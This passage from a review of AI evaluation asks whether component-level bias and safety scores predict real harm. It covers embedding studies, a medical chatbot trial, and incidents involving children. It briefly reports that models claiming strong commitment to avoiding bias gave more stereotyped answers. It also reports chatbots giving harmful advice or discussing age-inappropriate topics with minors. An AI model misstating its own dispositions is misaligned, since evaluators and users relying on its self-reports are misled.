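The few papers in the Rismani collection that covered monitoring over time tracked energy use or carbon emissions through training and deployment. Energy is easier to track because a kilowatt-hour is the same unit every year. A fairness or safety score is harder to compare over time when, for example, a bank replaces its model, changes its lending rules or starts attracting different applicants.

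Repeated measurement matters more for agents because they can change between tests even if nobody updates the model. Their notes accumulate, old instructions stay in memory and summaries leave out safety rules. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when models worked with very long texts. None of the 40 benchmarks systematically measures how safety changes over extended use. Li and colleagues recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions. For the bank's assistant, that could mean running the same test applications each month, first with its accumulated notes and then with the notes erased, to see whether its memory has changed how it treats people.

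## Whether a component's score predicts harm

Rismani and colleagues reviewed 257 papers and found none that traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Many of the papers gave preventing harm as a motive but measured a step before harm, such as offensive language in a model's output. The review covers computing research up to August 2023, so such a study may exist elsewhere or have appeared since. Most of the evidence so far covers one step at a time, from a model to its outputs, from outputs to what people do with them, or from use to harm.

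### What a tracing study would need

To find out whether a better score on the embedding association test would protect people like the nurse, the bank would need two versions of its assistant that differ in little besides that score. It would have to assign applications to the two versions at random, then record the assistant's explanations, the officers' decisions and what happened to the applicants over the following months, including those the bank refused.

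The study would also have to be large. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 18% of group B's applicants with the old version and 15% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 2,400 applicants from group B for each version. Only 200 apply each month, so it would take two years, and the bank might well replace the model before then.

Studying one link at a time is easier, but the results don't simply add up. Suppose the association score has a correlation of 0.5 with bias in the explanations, and that bias has a correlation of 0.5 with wrongful refusals. The correlation between the score and the refusals could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. If the relationships are linear and the score is connected to refusals only through the explanations, it is:

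0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The score would then explain about 6% of the variation in refusals. With a third link of the same strength, it would explain less than 2%.

A few measures cover more than one component. Rismani and colleagues point to MARS-Gym, a test framework for recommendation systems, which tracks sensitive information from the input through the model to the results. It does not cover the experience of the people who receive the recommendations.

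### From the model to its outputs

Researchers have studied the first link most closely for word embeddings. Many had adjusted embeddings to remove stereotypes, assuming that programs using the adjusted embeddings would treat people more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They knew of no earlier study that had confirmed it.

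The researchers trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used two methods to make them more or less biased. They either removed some sentences from the training text, such as those that pair women with housekeeping, or moved pairs of words closer together or further apart after training. They then built the embeddings into programs for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to, and for detecting hate speech. They compared each program's performance across groups, for example by checking whether it made more mistakes when a sentence described a female farmer than a male one.

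Across hundreds of trained models, association test scores did not correlate consistently with the programs' bias. The correlation was moderate and positive for coreference programs that used word2vec, but there was none for those that used fastText. In English hate speech detection, one method of changing the embeddings produced a positive correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program caught), and the other produced a negative one, so the two cancelled out in the combined data. The combined Spanish data showed no positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

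Part of the problem was that the two tests often measured different stereotypes. One version of the association test compared words for mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, used occupations. An embedding can link men with mathematics without linking them with the word "physician". In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists from each program's test data. The table gives the range of correlations they found between the association test and the programs' bias.

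| Program and type of bias | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech detection, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference and very little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because WinoBias checks whether a program links a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what the association test measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the words in it. They had also used the matched lists to make the embeddings more or less biased, which probably strengthened the coreference result.

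The bank's assistant writes whole explanations, so its case looks more like hate speech detection. Even for coreference, a good score did not guarantee equal performance on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. An embedding with an association score of zero could still produce a performance gap of about 0.1 between them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of test data can also create or remove a correlation. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, studied models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. They measured how easily gender information could be extracted from each model's internal representations. This explained 57% of the variation in one measure of bias in the predictions when they tested it on the biographies (r-squared 0.567), but only 2.5% when they tested it on WinoBias, a ready-made set of sentences (r-squared 0.025). A developer who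 used only WinoBias would have found almost no relationship between the models' internal bias and the bias in their predictions.

Measures of output can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov measured the correlation between the share of women in each occupation and the gap between women and men in the model's precision (the share of its guesses that are right). On the original test data, the correlation was 0.71. Some occupations in the biographies were heavily unbalanced by gender; more than 90% of the nurses, for example, were women. When Orgad and Belinkov removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation became −0.89, even though they had not changed the model. So if a model's score fails to predict a measure of its outputs, the problem may be the output measure.

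### Tests on large language models

These experiments used older, simpler technology than today's chatbots. The evidence on large language models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies found weak or negligible correlations after developers fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular task). Others found stronger correlations when people only gave the model instructions in a prompt. This may be because fine-tuning changes the model and prompting does not.

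Researchers have also compared measures that have little in common. One earlier study compared the probabilities a model gave to pairs of sentences with a classifier's ratings of text the model had written. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting results to such mismatches, and uses the same measure before and after prompting. This tests more fairly whether a bias carries over, but it doesn't help someone who has only an embedding score and wants to predict a different kind of behaviour.

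Some newer measures of a model's internals correlate with its behaviour. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces BiasLens, which compares how a model represents different concepts. On two versions of Google's Gemma 2, both small by current standards, BiasLens correlated positively with every measure of biased behaviour in the comparison, with one correlation close to 1. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) has a less encouraging result, given in its title. The bank should give the second paper more weight because it concerns whether associations affect decisions.

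Asking a model about itself has similar problems. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that broad personality questionnaires poorly predict how a model behaves on a specific task. Questions about the behaviour itself predict it substantially better under the right conditions. But models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers on tests of implicit bias. If the bank chose an assistant by asking each candidate how committed it was to fairness, it might pick one of the more biased ones.

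In both the embedding studies and the questionnaire study, tests predicted the behaviour of interest better when they closely resembled it, which supports testing outputs directly. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) also recommends this, because output measures may better predict harm in specific tasks. However, outputs can also be a poor guide to harm once people start using them.

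### From outputs to use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the second link in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read about a patient with everyday symptoms and had to name the health service the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right service for each.

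The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbot models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a service than the group without an assigned chatbot, and that group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

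| Source of help | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Person's own choice | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ performed worst of the three models on its own. In conversation, it named relevant conditions most often, but its users gave the worst final answers. The differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, ranking the models by their scores alone would have shown little about which one helped people most.

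The table also shows roughly where the answers went wrong. Performance fell by about 26 percentage points between the models working alone and what they said in conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. The first drop happened partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

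The second loss happened because people struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

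Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

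They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores across cases were unrelated to people's scores. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

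The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, while participants had to decide what to mention. But real patients have to decide that too, and they don't start with a written summary of their symptoms. The comparison with people using their own sources doesn't have this problem, and participants using chatbots did no better than that group.

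The trial also did not measure actual harm. The participants were not ill, and nobody missed treatment because of a wrong answer. People who were frightened or in pain might have considered the chatbot's advice more carefully, or less carefully, than the participants did.

The models are also old, since the trial ran from August to October 2024. In a later study described in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would help with the first loss. But a higher exam score is weak evidence of this, because exam scores were a poor guide in the trial. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains will carry over to real users.

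Expertise doesn't always solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. So the bank can't assume experienced loan officers will make good use of an accurate assistant.

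### From use to harm

Incident records start with cases in which people were hurt or plausibly could have been. Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI by the failure most directly connected to the harm.

| Failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that violated the norms of its setting (398) |
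| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

In one case, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues classified the case under over-reliance or misleadingly human design, which they count as part of deployment. They note that every message in such a relationship could pass a safety check, so a test of single answers could miss the danger.

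They conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to anticipate the kinds of harm to children that reports most often describe. The table supports this somewhat, but less than it first appears to.

Coding only the failure closest to the harm tends to favour deployment and misuse over model faults, which usually come earlier in the chain of events. The coders also agreed less on failures than on harms, and Jiao and colleagues treat the links between the two as associations, not causes.

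However, the ranking could stay the same even if many incidents were recoded. Coders would have to move 292 of the 779 deployment incidents (37%) to model behaviour for model behaviour to become the larger group. Moving the 146 incidents of over-reliance and misleading design would be more plausible, since a model's training affects how human it seems. Model behaviour would then account for 26% of incidents and deployment for 48%.

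Reporting bias is harder to correct. A well-known product can generate many reports, while slow harms, some of which could come from model failures, may go unreported. If a homework assistant explained fractions slightly worse to children who write in a second language, thousands of them might fall behind without anyone reporting an incident.

The failure codes also don't determine which test would have caught the problem. In 2023, Snap released a chatbot called My AI in an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues code this as a deployment failure, which is reasonable because the same conversation might have been acceptable with an adult. But the Washington Post, whose article they cite, found the problem by testing the chatbot's answers. Snap could have run the same test on the outputs before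 release if it had thought to pose as a 13-year-old.

Finally, a collection of incidents can't show how well a test score predicts harm, because it leaves out the systems that hurt nobody. Suppose 1,000 AI products take a safety test, with these results:

| | Products | Products that later harm a child |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Passed the test | 900 | 45 (5%) |

Products that failed the test were twice as likely to cause harm, but 45 of the 55 harmful products (82%) had passed it, so someone who studied only the incidents might conclude that the test was useless. Jiao and colleagues' dataset for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* has no benchmark scores for the products involved. Testing the claim in the title would require adding those scores, along with similar products that have no recorded incidents.

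### Acting on a score before release

A measure can be worth taking even if it predicts harm poorly. Barocas and colleagues argue that component tests make it easier to find the causes of a problem, and that a developer can run them before anyone outside the company uses the system. If the bank finds that its loan records contain few applicants from group B, it can collect more data without first estimating how many people the shortage would hurt.

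*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) finds that, for models that connect images with text, the training data predict a model's score on an association test. A developer who cared about that score could therefore choose a different dataset before training. But the "downstream performance" in the title refers to standard tasks such as classifying images, so the study doesn't show that a different dataset would reduce harm.

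Rismani and colleagues defend the measures. They think the problem lies in how people apply and interpret them, and want evaluators to separate measures of hazards from measures of the harm people experience. If the bank tests the assistant's explanations and finds offensive text, it has found a hazard it can fix. It would be wrong only if it reported the test score as the amount of harm it had prevented.

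This defence is weaker when developers try to improve the score itself. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that some popular methods for removing bias from embeddings leave each word with much the same neighbours as before. They would expect such methods to improve the association score without making a program fairer. The bank should therefore test the explanations after changing the embeddings, and test what officers decide after changing the explanations.

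A company can also run that last test before release. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the final sample. The doctors, the researchers' time and the software would have added to the cost, but the total would still be small for a company about to offer medical advice to the public. The bank could do the same by testing its officers on past loans. If the officers made most of their mistakes on applicants with short credit histories, the bank could then test the model's scores and the assistant's explanations for those applicants to decide which to fix first.
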